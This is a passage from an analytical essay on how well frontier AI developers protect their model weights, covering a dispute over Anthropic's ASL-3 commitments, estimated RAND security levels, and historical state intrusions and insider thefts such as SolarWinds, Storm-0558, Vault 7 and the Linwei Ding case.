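There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic is keeping the lower promise it made. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that it isn't, once the staff of its cloud providers count as possible thieves. (The RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.)

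The argument starts with the attackers that ASL-3 covers, which include corporate espionage teams. Google, Microsoft and Amazon host Anthropic's weights, so these should include teams at those three companies. Such teams would have unusual advantages, because their employers own the buildings and control the machines, and any machine that runs the model needs the decrypted weights in memory. Unless Anthropic has negotiated much stronger protections than other cloud customers get, it probably couldn't stop them and so probably isn't meeting the standard.

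Anthropic's defenders have given two answers that are hard to reconcile. One is that the threat is out of scope, because ASL-3 excludes "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders by their access, so a cloud technician with physical access to the server might count as one. The critic replies that the exclusion is for people Anthropic has authorized, and that it hasn't authorized most data center managers and executives at Amazon or Google. Anthropic would surely call it theft if they took the weights.

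The other answer is that unauthorized cloud staff are in scope, even those with physical access to the machines, but Anthropic is highly protected against them. This could well be true, but outsiders can't check it because the contracts and configurations are secret. The critic has a similar problem, since the argument is based on what cloud companies normally offer, not on knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements.

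Cloud companies may have no team that would try to steal from Anthropic. A cloud company that robbed its own customer would risk its entire business, and its executives would have to be reckless to approve it. The theft is therefore unlikely, but that doesn't settle whether Anthropic meets the standard, which concerns how well protected it is if such a team does try. In another passage of the May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers", which would include a rogue group inside a cloud company.

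The critic seems to have the better reading of the text, but hasn't shown that the protections are missing. The dispute depends mostly on whether every outside server that runs the weights uses hardware-protected memory, with the keys under Anthropic's control. If so, the cloud companies' staff would find it very hard to copy the weights. The accusation is probably right about any servers that lack that protection.

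The same facts matter more for whether Anthropic meets RAND's SL3 than for whether it keeps its promise to meet ASL-3, which is a weaker standard. Anthropic could comply fully with ASL-3 and still be below SL3. OpenAI has much the same exposure through Microsoft.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The *Financial Times* rating covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, and much less is public about the other three.

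Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so fewer outsiders need to be near the weights. It has also been defending itself against governments for much longer than the younger companies have. But its published aim for most dangerous models is only Security Level 2+, and one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, copied confidential AI files to a personal account. Google says its real security may often exceed its recommendations, but it hasn't published evidence of this.

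Constantin reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This means fewer people can overhear a conversation or look at a screen, but it is almost no evidence of how secure the servers are, since they are somewhere else. Meta published the weights of its leading models for years, so it may have less practice than its rivals at keeping them secret.

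Little is known about xAI's security beyond its stated aim of stopping a motivated non-state thief. Meeting that aim would put xAI near SL3, but there seems to be no outside review or detailed list of controls to suggest whether it has.

### A range for each developer

A developer's security level is set by its least protected copy of the weights, which is a reason for the ranges to extend further down than up. Suppose a company keeps its weights in five environments, such as training, research, storage and two clouds, and each has a 90% chance of meeting SL3. If those chances were independent, there would be a 59% chance that all five met it. In practice one security team's habits affect all five, so the true figure would be higher, but still below 90%.

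| Developer | Likely range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SL2 to SL3, most likely just below SL3 | High that it is below SL4; moderate that it is close to SL3 |
| OpenAI | SL2 to SL3, most likely just below SL3 | Fairly high that it is below SL4; low to moderate for the rest |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to slightly above SL3 | Low |
| Meta | SL1 to SL3 | Very low |
| xAI | SL1 to SL3 | Very low |

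The upper limit for Anthropic is the best-supported entry in the table because it is based on the company's own admission as well as the reported reviews. OpenAI has made no equivalent admission about particular attackers, so its upper limit depends more on two unnamed people and on Rosen.

The main reason to doubt that Google, Meta or xAI has reached SL4 is that it would be difficult to hide. A developer would need special hardware from its suppliers, far stricter vetting, and working rules that its researchers would complain about. It would also have a strong reason to advertise its SL4 security to governments and banks. None of the three has claimed SL4, though Google is the most likely to have better security than it has disclosed.

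## How states have broken into well-defended companies

RAND's ratings imply that a state would probably get past the defenses of a company at SL2 or SL3, but those ratings are expert judgments. Five state attacks on companies with professional security staff offer a partial check. Each company held something compact and valuable, such as source code, cryptographic keys or money. Most of the details come from the companies or US government investigators.

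### Google, 2009

Google detected intruders in its corporate network in mid-December 2009. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the attack came from China, and the intruders stole some of the company's intellectual property. The same campaign, now called Operation Aurora, targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google thought a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date.

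The attackers got in through a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that let a web page take over an employee's computer. Microsoft said at the time that the attacks it had seen worked only against version 6 of the browser, which was more than eight years old, so outdated software seems to have helped them. Google did not say when they first got in, so it is unknown how long they went undetected.

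The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts, gives more detail about Aurora in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group behind the attack looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it, and the places where companies kept the keys for their login cookies. With those, it could have forged logins instead of stealing passwords one at a time.

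Google responded by rebuilding its login system. Where possible, it now records every login credential it issues, so it can reject forgeries. It also replaces signing keys automatically, requires a hardware device as a second factor, and no longer trusts a computer just because it is on the company network. Google doesn't appear to have published the cost of these changes.

### RSA and Lockheed Martin, 2011

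The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a constantly changing login code. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and RSA kept copies of the seeds. Tens of millions of people used the tokens, so anyone who had the copies could generate login codes for many of them.

The attack on RSA in early 2011 began with emails to only four employees, according to Rashid (2011) in *RSA Executive Reveals More SecurID Breach Details*. Wanner (2011), in *RSA/EMC*, adds that the targets weren't prominent. The email landed in the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the attached spreadsheet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA hackers exploited Adobe Flash vulnerability*. The spreadsheet used a zero-day in Adobe's Flash Player to install a program that let the attackers control the computer.

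From there the attackers gained higher privileges and moved on to more valuable machines. Virus Bulletin's *RSA gives insight into anatomy of attack on its systems* (2011) describes how they packed the files into password-protected archives, sent them to a hacked server outside the company, collected them and deleted the copies.

RSA found the intruders fairly quickly. According to Krebs (2011), a Chinese hacker announced a new Flash zero-day on February 28, and RSA disclosed the breach on March 17. *18 Days From 0day to 8K* (Carr, 2011) treats this as the zero-day the attackers used, which would mean they had at most about 18 days before the disclosure. Teaching slides from Boston University put RSA's published cost at about $66 million, part of it for replacing tokens.

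In May 2011, someone used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and F-22 fighter jets. An unnamed source inside Lockheed, quoted in the Boston University slides, said the attackers came through its remote access system and apparently had the seeds and the tokens' serial numbers. Lockheed said it detected the attack almost immediately and lost no customer, program or employee data.

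Lockheed's case is one of the few public examples of a company stopping an attacker who had already defeated one of its defenses, though the account is Lockheed's own. Because of RSA's disclosure, Lockheed also had two months' warning that SecurID might no longer be safe.

### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that many companies and government agencies used to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) had broken into SolarWinds by January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. A cybersecurity firm found the first evidence of the break-in in November 2020, about 22 months later.

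The SVR altered the automated system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program, so the malicious code appeared only in the finished program and checking the source code would not have revealed it. SolarWinds found that the intruders had rehearsed this in October 2019. Customers could download updates containing the malicious code from late March to early June 2020, and it lay dormant for about two weeks after installation.

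Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version of SolarWinds' software. The SVR chose fewer than 100 of them to hack, including nine federal agencies. It also took some employees' email and probably source code from SolarWinds itself, though the company couldn't determine what was in the files the intruders had moved.

Nobody knows how the SVR first got into SolarWinds. SolarWinds' *Questions for the Record* (2021), a set of written answers to the Senate, lists three likely routes: a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing, and stolen credentials. The company had no data from before January 2019, so it couldn't decide between them or rule out earlier access. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the SVR needed anything rare to get in, although what it did afterwards took unusual skill.

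SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way. The company planned to spend $20 million to $25 million in 2021 on security, insurance and professional fees, according to CRN's *SolarWinds To Spend Up To $25M On Security Following Attack*. Its preliminary first-quarter results list $18 million to $19 million in incident costs, about 7% of the revenue implied by the same table (SolarWinds, 2021). The chief executive told Fortune (2021) that the new ways of developing software had raised expenses by 10 to 15%.

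Some customers escaped the supply-chain attack through ordinary precautions. The malicious code needed to contact the SVR for instructions, so it could do nothing on a server that was blocked from connecting to the internet. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, says its own monitoring software blocked the attackers' next step on one of its Orion servers.

### Microsoft, 2023 and 2024

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organizations and more than 500 people among the victims. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

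The group used a stolen signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's login system uses to mark a user's login token as genuine. With the key, the group could make its own tokens and log in as other people without their passwords. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But staff replaced these keys by hand, and after the procedure contributed to a major outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing them. It had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let the group use it to open business and government mail.

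The State Department detected the intrusion on June 15, a month after the first known access, using a rule it had written to search its logs for unusual activity. It had paid extra for these detailed logs, which few if any other victims had. Microsoft, whose key the intruders had used, learned of the intrusion from the department.

Microsoft never found out how or when Storm-0558 stole the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer. It knew the group had accessed its corporate network in 2021 through the infected laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. In September 2023 it suggested publicly that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realized that it had no crash dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement.

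The Board concluded that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that other big cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked.

By the time the Board reported, the SVR had broken into Microsoft too. Microsoft, which calls the group Midnight Blizzard, detected the intrusion on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks after it began (Microsoft, 2024). The attackers had tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts until one worked. That account belonged to an old test environment and had no second authentication factor, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). The attackers then found an old test application that still had high privileges in the corporate network, and used it to give themselves access to employees' mailboxes.

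The hackers read the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and security staff. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Executives Hacked*, called it "nutty" that a test account could lead to executives' email. Microsoft (2024) first reported no sign of access to source code, but announced in March that the group had used information from the emails to reach some source code and internal systems, and was still attacking.

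In response, Microsoft assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, or more than $6 billion at an assumed $200,000 per engineer per year. The work covered far more than these two break-ins. Microsoft also made senior leaders' pay depend partly on security, according to an earlier progress report, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024).

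### Bybit, 2025

Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, on February 21, 2025. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. The stolen coins were in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, using keys stored in separate hardware devices.

The thieves went through Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare its transfers. They took over a Safe developer's computer on February 4 and used its access to change the code on Safe's website. When Bybit's staff opened what looked like a routine transfer, the altered page sent their devices a different instruction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. The thieves wrote the code to act only against Bybit's wallet, so Safe's other customers noticed nothing unusual.

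Bybit noticed the theft almost at once, because the coins were gone and anyone could watch them move on a public ledger. Safe had been compromised for 17 days by then. Bybit covered the loss within about three days by borrowing and buying replacement coins, and offered a reward of up to 10% of anything recovered. It doesn't appear to have published what it then spent on security.

The attackers exploited a supplier with weaker defenses than its customer and staff who had no independent way to check the transactions they were signing, rather than stealing the keys from the hardware devices. Requiring more approvals would not have helped much if every approver looked at the same false page.

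### Rare techniques and ordinary lapses

The security levels in this table are rough estimates, because RAND's scale dates from 2024 and grades the protection of model weights.

| Intrusion | Rare technique | Ordinary lapse | Time to detection | Rough level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Browser zero-day | Apparently an outdated browser | Unknown | SL2 |
| RSA | Flash zero-day | Employee opened junk email; attackers could reach the seeds from the office network | At most about 18 days | SL2 |
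| SolarWinds | Hidden changes to the build system | Unknown for the entry; too few old logs | 22 months | SL1 to SL2 |
| Microsoft, Storm-0558 | Expert knowledge of login systems; possibly the key theft | Old key still valid; faulty check; infected laptop | A month for the email, never for the key theft | SL2, with some parts higher |
| Microsoft, Midnight Blizzard | None needed to get in | No second factor; excessive privileges | About seven weeks | Below SL1 at the point of entry |
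| Bybit | Website code aimed at one customer | Unchecked signing; weaker supplier | 17 days at Safe, almost none at Bybit | SL2 |

None of the companies was at SL4 and probably none was fully at SL3, so the break-ins are consistent with RAND's scale but don't test whether SL4 would have stopped the attackers. They show that large companies with real security teams had serious gaps and that states found them. This supports a modest version of the claim that a good commercial defense fails against a determined state.

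Midnight Blizzard's password guess would probably have been useless if the account had required a second factor. Storm-0558 needed several of Microsoft's mistakes at once. If Microsoft had replaced the 2016 key on schedule, the key wouldn't have worked in 2023, and if it had checked the key's type, the group couldn't have used it to read government email. The Cyber Safety Review Board lists eight protections that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the intrusion, and at least one major cloud company already used each of them.

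A frontier developer just below SL3 could remove old accounts, require a second factor for every login, keep logs for years and inspect its suppliers without redesigning any chips. Those steps wouldn't bring it to SL4, but they would have stopped or exposed much of what happened at the companies in this section.

### Why lapses can be expensive to fix

A single lapse is usually easy to fix, but a company has to find it first. Microsoft reports that it had removed 6.3 million old or unused tenants (separate areas of its cloud, each with its own accounts) by April 2025 and retired another 560,000 later that year. Midnight Blizzard had needed only one such tenant to break in. Microsoft also reports that 99.6% of its users and devices have a second factor for signing in. In a company with 200,000 accounts, the remaining 0.4% would be 800 accounts.

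A frontier developer has far fewer old systems than Microsoft, so it should be able to get closer to 100% for less money. But it is also growing fast and adding cloud providers, which is how companies accumulate forgotten accounts. AI developers also buy other companies, and the laptop that let Storm-0558 into Microsoft in 2021 came from an acquisition.

Hindsight can also exaggerate the role of mistakes, because every large network has some and investigators nearly always find one. A state with a stock of zero-days has good reason to save them when guessing a password will work. Midnight Blizzard's use of a guessed password is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if the guess had failed. When Microsoft blocked Storm-0558's stolen key in June 2023, the group almost immediately switched to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

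Phishing was less likely to succeed than a master key, and it was easier to detect. Even if an attacker has other methods, closing the easy routes makes it spend more and risk more. An intelligence service that can afford a hundred cheap operations may be able to afford only a few expensive ones, so a company benefits from closing the easy routes unless it is near the top of the service's list of targets, as a frontier AI developer may well be.

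Google's history since 2009 is some evidence that thorough improvements work. Google told the Cyber Safety Review Board that at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 had links to the group behind Aurora and the RSA theft. If it is broadly the same group, it had been targeting login systems for 14 years. Google and other cloud companies redesigned their login systems in response. Microsoft kept an old system and had the key stolen. No comparable theft from Google has become public.

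This comparison is weak evidence, because the group may have attacked Microsoft for the email that American officials keep there, and Google may have had a theft that it never detected. But the same kind of attacker apparently found one large company much easier to break into than another, which is hard to reconcile with the view that defense against a state is hopeless.

### Failed attacks and undetected thefts

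Most failed attacks never become public. A company gains little by announcing that it stopped a spy, and it often can't tell who the attacker was. Suppose a state attacks 100 companies and breaks into ten. If five of the break-ins become public but only one of the 90 failures does, outsiders will see five successes in six attacks. They might conclude that states succeed 83% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Lockheed and Palo Alto Networks are among the few companies that have disclosed failed attacks against them, and both had a commercial reason to do so.

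Undetected thefts bias the record the other way, making states look less successful than they are. They also make states look less skilled, because clumsy operations are easier to find. If a state carries out ten thefts by exploiting lapses and ten with rare techniques, and defenders discover half of the first group but only a tenth of the second, lapses will account for five of the six known cases. The table above could be skewed in the same way.

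Some of these five cases nearly went undetected. SolarWinds' customers learned of the attack because one security firm looked closely enough. The State Department discovered Storm-0558 using logs it had paid extra for, and Microsoft's standard logs went back only 30 days. GAO warned that the SVR might still have hidden access to some networks after the cleanup. The Cyber Safety Review Board wants cloud companies to keep logs of access to signing keys for at least two years after a key expires, which would let investigators reconstruct a theft once someone suspects one.

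The six intrusions in this sample may also represent only three attackers. The SVR carried out both SolarWinds and Midnight Blizzard, and a single Chinese group may have been involved in Aurora, RSA and Storm-0558. The sample includes no thefts by people with legitimate access, which leave a different kind of record.

Nobody knows how large either bias is, so these cases can't be used to calculate a state's success rate. The cases do show that states can get into companies like these and stay for weeks or months. That is enough to reject a developer's claim that its ordinary commercial security will stop a state, but not to determine how much better its security would have to be.

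### How weights differ from cryptographic keys

A typical signing key is about 2 kilobytes, so a 2-terabyte set of weights is about a billion times larger. Over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second, a thief could send the key in less than a fiftieth of a second but would need 185 days to send the weights. A key can even leave by accident in a crash dump, as Microsoft suspected had happened with one of its own. Limiting outgoing data can therefore be very effective at protecting weights, although it is useless for protecting keys.

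Keys have a different advantage in that a company can lock them in a hardware security module, a small tamper-resistant computer that creates the key inside itself and has no function for releasing it. A server sends the module data to sign, and the module returns only the signature. An intruder who controls the server can request signatures for as long as the access lasts, but can't take the key.

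A signing module needs only one short key and a simple calculation, so it can fit on a card. The equivalent for model weights would be a sealed machine that accepts a question and returns an answer. A frontier model uses a large share of its weights for every token, and those weights are spread over many chips, so the sealed machine would have to contain those chips and the connections between them. Confidential computing is an attempt to approximate this with ordinary data center equipment.

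Microsoft took years to make this change even for keys. It moved its signing keys into hardware modules by September 2024, more than a year after it discovered the theft. Microsoft says that by November 2025 it had moved about 95% of the machines that sign logins for its business accounts to confidential computing. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that traditional modules may not work at every scale, and recommends isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible. A frontier developer would have to protect far larger calculations in a similar way, on equipment that it replaces every few years.

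Sealing the weights would also not stop attackers from misusing the model where it runs. Bybit's keys never left their devices, but the thieves stole its cryptocurrency by changing what the devices signed. Someone who controlled the servers around a sealed model could query it and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy would be worse than the original, and the developer could cut off the attacker's access once it noticed.

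Stolen keys are much easier to deal with than stolen model weights. Microsoft stopped Storm-0558's forged logins by canceling the stolen key, and RSA could replace its tokens. A developer can't cancel stolen weights and can only wait for them to become obsolete.

Theft of model weights would probably also be harder to discover than these thefts. Storm-0558 exposed itself by using the stolen key to open mailboxes on Microsoft's servers, and Bybit's coins visibly moved. Someone may notice a stolen login key because the thief has to use it on the systems of the victim or its customers, whereas a state can run stolen weights entirely on its own machines. The developer would therefore probably have to catch the theft while it was happening.

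The size of the weights should make their theft easier to detect, but they are in constant use, and a thief who can disguise a transfer as one of the developer's own does not have to copy them out slowly to avoid notice.

The detection times in these cases give some idea of how much protection the slow route would offer. At 1 megabit per second, Midnight Blizzard could have moved about a quarter of a 2-terabyte model in its seven weeks, and the SVR could have moved all of it three times in its 22 months inside SolarWinds. If compression cut the transfer to ten days, even the 17 days that North Korea's hackers spent inside Safe would have been enough.

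## How insiders have taken secrets from companies and governments

Employees already have accounts and good reasons to be on the network, so a second login factor or a patched browser does little to stop them from stealing secrets. The employer has to choose people carefully, limit what each person can reach, and notice when someone misuses that access. Governments have been trying to do this for much longer than AI developers, and with legal powers that companies lack.

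### Fuchs and Hall at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work into strict compartments. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, was a partial exception. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss each other's work because the design problems involved more than one team. Army censors still read the mail there, and guards controlled the gates.

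Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain in 1933, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a British team. He had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. MI5, the British security service, had an old report that he was a communist, but it came from a consulate of Nazi Germany and MI5 gave it little weight. Britain vouched for Fuchs, and Groves accepted that. In June 1945, about six weeks before the first test, Fuchs met a courier in Santa Fe and handed over a description of the plutonium bomb.

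Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets in late 1944 because he feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Neither he nor Klaus Fuchs, another physicist there, knew that the other was spying, so Moscow could check their accounts against each other.

American codebreakers caught Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall by reading old Soviet telegrams, after all of the Manhattan Project's own controls had missed them. The codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, eight years after he began spying, and he confessed the next January. A British court sentenced him to 14 years, of which he served nine. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him, probably because a trial would have exposed the codebreaking. The public learned what Hall had done only in the 1990s.

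The Soviet Union tested a near copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway thought the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies that spying saved them around two years. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that it saved them at least 18 months. Both figures may be too high, because the Soviet program was also short of uranium, and its leaders distrusted the stolen information enough to have scientists redo much of the work.

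Fuchs and Hall stole knowledge, which a physicist can carry in his head. Their cases are therefore better evidence about how to protect algorithmic insights than about how to protect weights.

### Vault 7

The CIA's loss of its hacking tools is a closer parallel to the theft of model weights, because the thief had to copy a large amount of data. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had tools from the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence, in a collection it called Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and as much as 34 terabytes in spring 2016.

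The upper figure equals 17 copies of a 2-terabyte model. But it was an early estimate, and the evidence at the later trial concerned about 1 terabyte, according to a passage in Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*. One terabyte would still be half of such a model.

The CIA's range was so wide because the agency didn't monitor what users did on the network that held the tools or keep a thorough record of activity on its servers. It also had no effective controls on removable drives. Staff shared administrator passwords, and most of the sensitive tools weren't in separate compartments. The network nevertheless "complied with all Agency requirements".

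The thief was Joshua Schulte, a developer who had also administered one of the servers. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he did it. In March 2016, managers moved him to another branch after he had a dispute with a colleague. In April, he used his administrator powers to restore his control of a project. The CIA noticed, warned him, and ordered that developers lose those powers.

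But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session before the change, and it stayed open. On the evening of April 20, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his privileges and copy the tool archive from the backups. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files.

The CIA had identified the right person and taken roughly the right step, but it lost the archive because nobody closed the session. It learned of the theft from WikiLeaks nearly 11 months later. The task force wrote that if a state had received the files and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Prosecutors said the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars. Schulte's 40-year sentence also covers other crimes, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

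The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the archive's Gold folder, which held the finished versions of the tools. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of the tools, even though the newer ones would have been easier to exploit. This is some of the only real evidence that size can protect a secret from an insider, although it depends partly on guessing why WikiLeaks hadn't published the newer versions.

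Outsiders rarely see a review this frank. Prosecutors used redacted excerpts as evidence in court, and Senator Ron Wyden then obtained them from the Justice Department, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

### The Shadow Brokers

In the summer of 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools that had very probably come from the NSA. It later published many of them for free. North Korean hackers used one of them, EternalBlue, to spread the WannaCry ransomware, and Russian hackers built it into NotPetya, which caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Ten years later nobody has faced charges for the leak, according to *Ghost hackers* (2026).

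An insider may not have taken the tools. Four people with direct knowledge of the investigation told Reuters (2016) that it was focusing on the theory that an NSA operative carelessly left them on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, considered whether a mole had supplied them. He guessed that any such mole was already under arrest by the time of the leak, because an intelligence service that exposes a working source will have trouble recruiting another.

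Another possible source of the Shadow Brokers' material is Harold Martin, an NSA contractor. When federal agents raided his home in August 2016, they found 50 terabytes of government information, dating from 1996 onward, in the house, his car and an unlocked shed. Investigators alleged that he had access to the same material as the Shadow Brokers. But the group kept publishing while he was in custody, and prosecutors never charged him with passing anything on. He pleaded guilty to keeping defense information under a deal that called for nine years in prison (Associated Press, 2019, *Mystery of NSA leak lingers as stolen document case winds up*).

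Even if Martin had nothing to do with the leak, his case shows how badly the controls on contractors could fail. He held clearances throughout his roughly 20-year career and still had access three years after Edward Snowden, who had worked for the same contractor, exposed the NSA's surveillance programs. The agency doesn't seem to have caught him through its own monitoring. Politico reported that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, told the US government that a Twitter account linked to him had contacted it.

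The NSA may also have lost some of the tools by using them. CBS News' *Hackers linked to China repurposed NSA's cyberweapons, report says* describes the security company Symantec's finding that a group linked to China had used the tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers released them to the public. The group may have captured them during an NSA attack. Model weights should be easier to keep in this respect, because a developer can run a model without sending the weights to customers, whereas an agency has to send a hacking tool to its enemy's computer to use it.

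### Linwei Ding

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect thousands of them into a supercomputer, but there is no sign that he took model weights.

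Google already had many of the recommended controls. It logged file transfers, required a second factor, compared badge records with login locations, and limited network access for staff traveling in China. Ding copied text from the documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A thousand PDFs are much smaller than a set of weights, so a cap on outgoing data wouldn't have stopped him.

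Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work required them. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury found that the documents were trade secrets, but this doesn't mean that Google tightly restricted access to them, because the law requires only reasonable protection for trade secrets.

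Google noticed a new upload in December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google apparently didn't search his older activity until December 29, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a startup. By then, the record of his first uploads was 19 months old. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for January 7, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

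A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand. Chhabria found no indication that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. He said the evidence "merely suggested" that Ding wanted to make money from them, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

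On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

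As the law now stands, this was an ordinary theft by someone who hoped to get rich. The theft was also much easier than anything a state would have to attempt, and it succeeded for a year and a half against a company with better security than most.

### What the agencies' failures prove

The CIA and NSA can question applicants under a polygraph, interview their neighbors, search intelligence files and prosecute people who lie on the forms. Insiders still stole secrets from both agencies, and Martin hoarded classified material for longer than OpenAI has existed. Marlisa Smith, the NSA's head of security and counterintelligence, told the Associated Press that the risk from insiders "will never be down to zero". To prevent theft through vetting alone, a developer would have to screen people better than these agencies do, with weaker tools.

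Thefts like these become famous because they are unusual, so they don't show that the effort is pointless. In a 2017 study for the US Defense Department, Katherine Herbig counted 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses since 1947. That is about three a year, while millions of people have held clearances. She could count only known cases, but the true number would have to be many times higher to make up a large share of cleared staff.

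Some secrets also last as long as they are needed. By the end of the Second World War, around 10,000 people worked at or for Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes. One of them, John Cairncross, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. But Germany, from which Britain most needed to hide the codebreaking, never found out about it during the war.

Delaying a theft is useful even if the secret eventually gets out. Suppose a stolen model would give a state an advantage for 12 months, after which anyone could download an equally good one. Security that delays the theft by nine months reduces that advantage to three months. The same delay achieves much less if the state can use the stolen model to train better ones, because it might then stay ahead even after models as good as the stolen one are public.

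The Vault 7 case is also weaker evidence against strict controls than it first appears, because the CIA hadn't applied them to the network Schulte stole from. Known measures might have stopped him. The task force blamed the lapse on pressure to build new tools and a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". AI developers have the same kind of culture and more commercial pressure, so they may well forgo strict controls too.

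### What a private employer can check

An American company can check an applicant's identity, degrees, past jobs and criminal record, usually with written consent. It can forbid outside jobs and require staff to disclose foreign business interests, which would have revealed both of Ding's startups if he had told the truth. It can monitor work devices within the limits of state privacy law. But without access to intelligence files, it could easily miss a trained agent with a clean record.

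Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. The ban may not weaken screening much, because the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded in 2003 that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for screening staff at the national laboratories.

A developer worried about China can't legally refuse to hire people because they were born there. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, and immigration law protects refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents from employers who prefer citizens. Both laws have exceptions for jobs where the government imposes a security or citizenship requirement, but a company can't create such a requirement on its own. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum. SpaceX cited export controls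 in its defense, and the department dropped the case in 2025.

Excluding foreigners would also deprive a developer of much of its talent. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that about 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. A company that turned these researchers away would fall behind rivals that hired them, and some of the researchers would go to work for Chinese developers.

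Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. Hall, Schulte and Martin were all Americans. Fuchs was a foreigner, but the useful warning about him was his politics, which MI5 already knew about.

### The costs of suspicion and coercion

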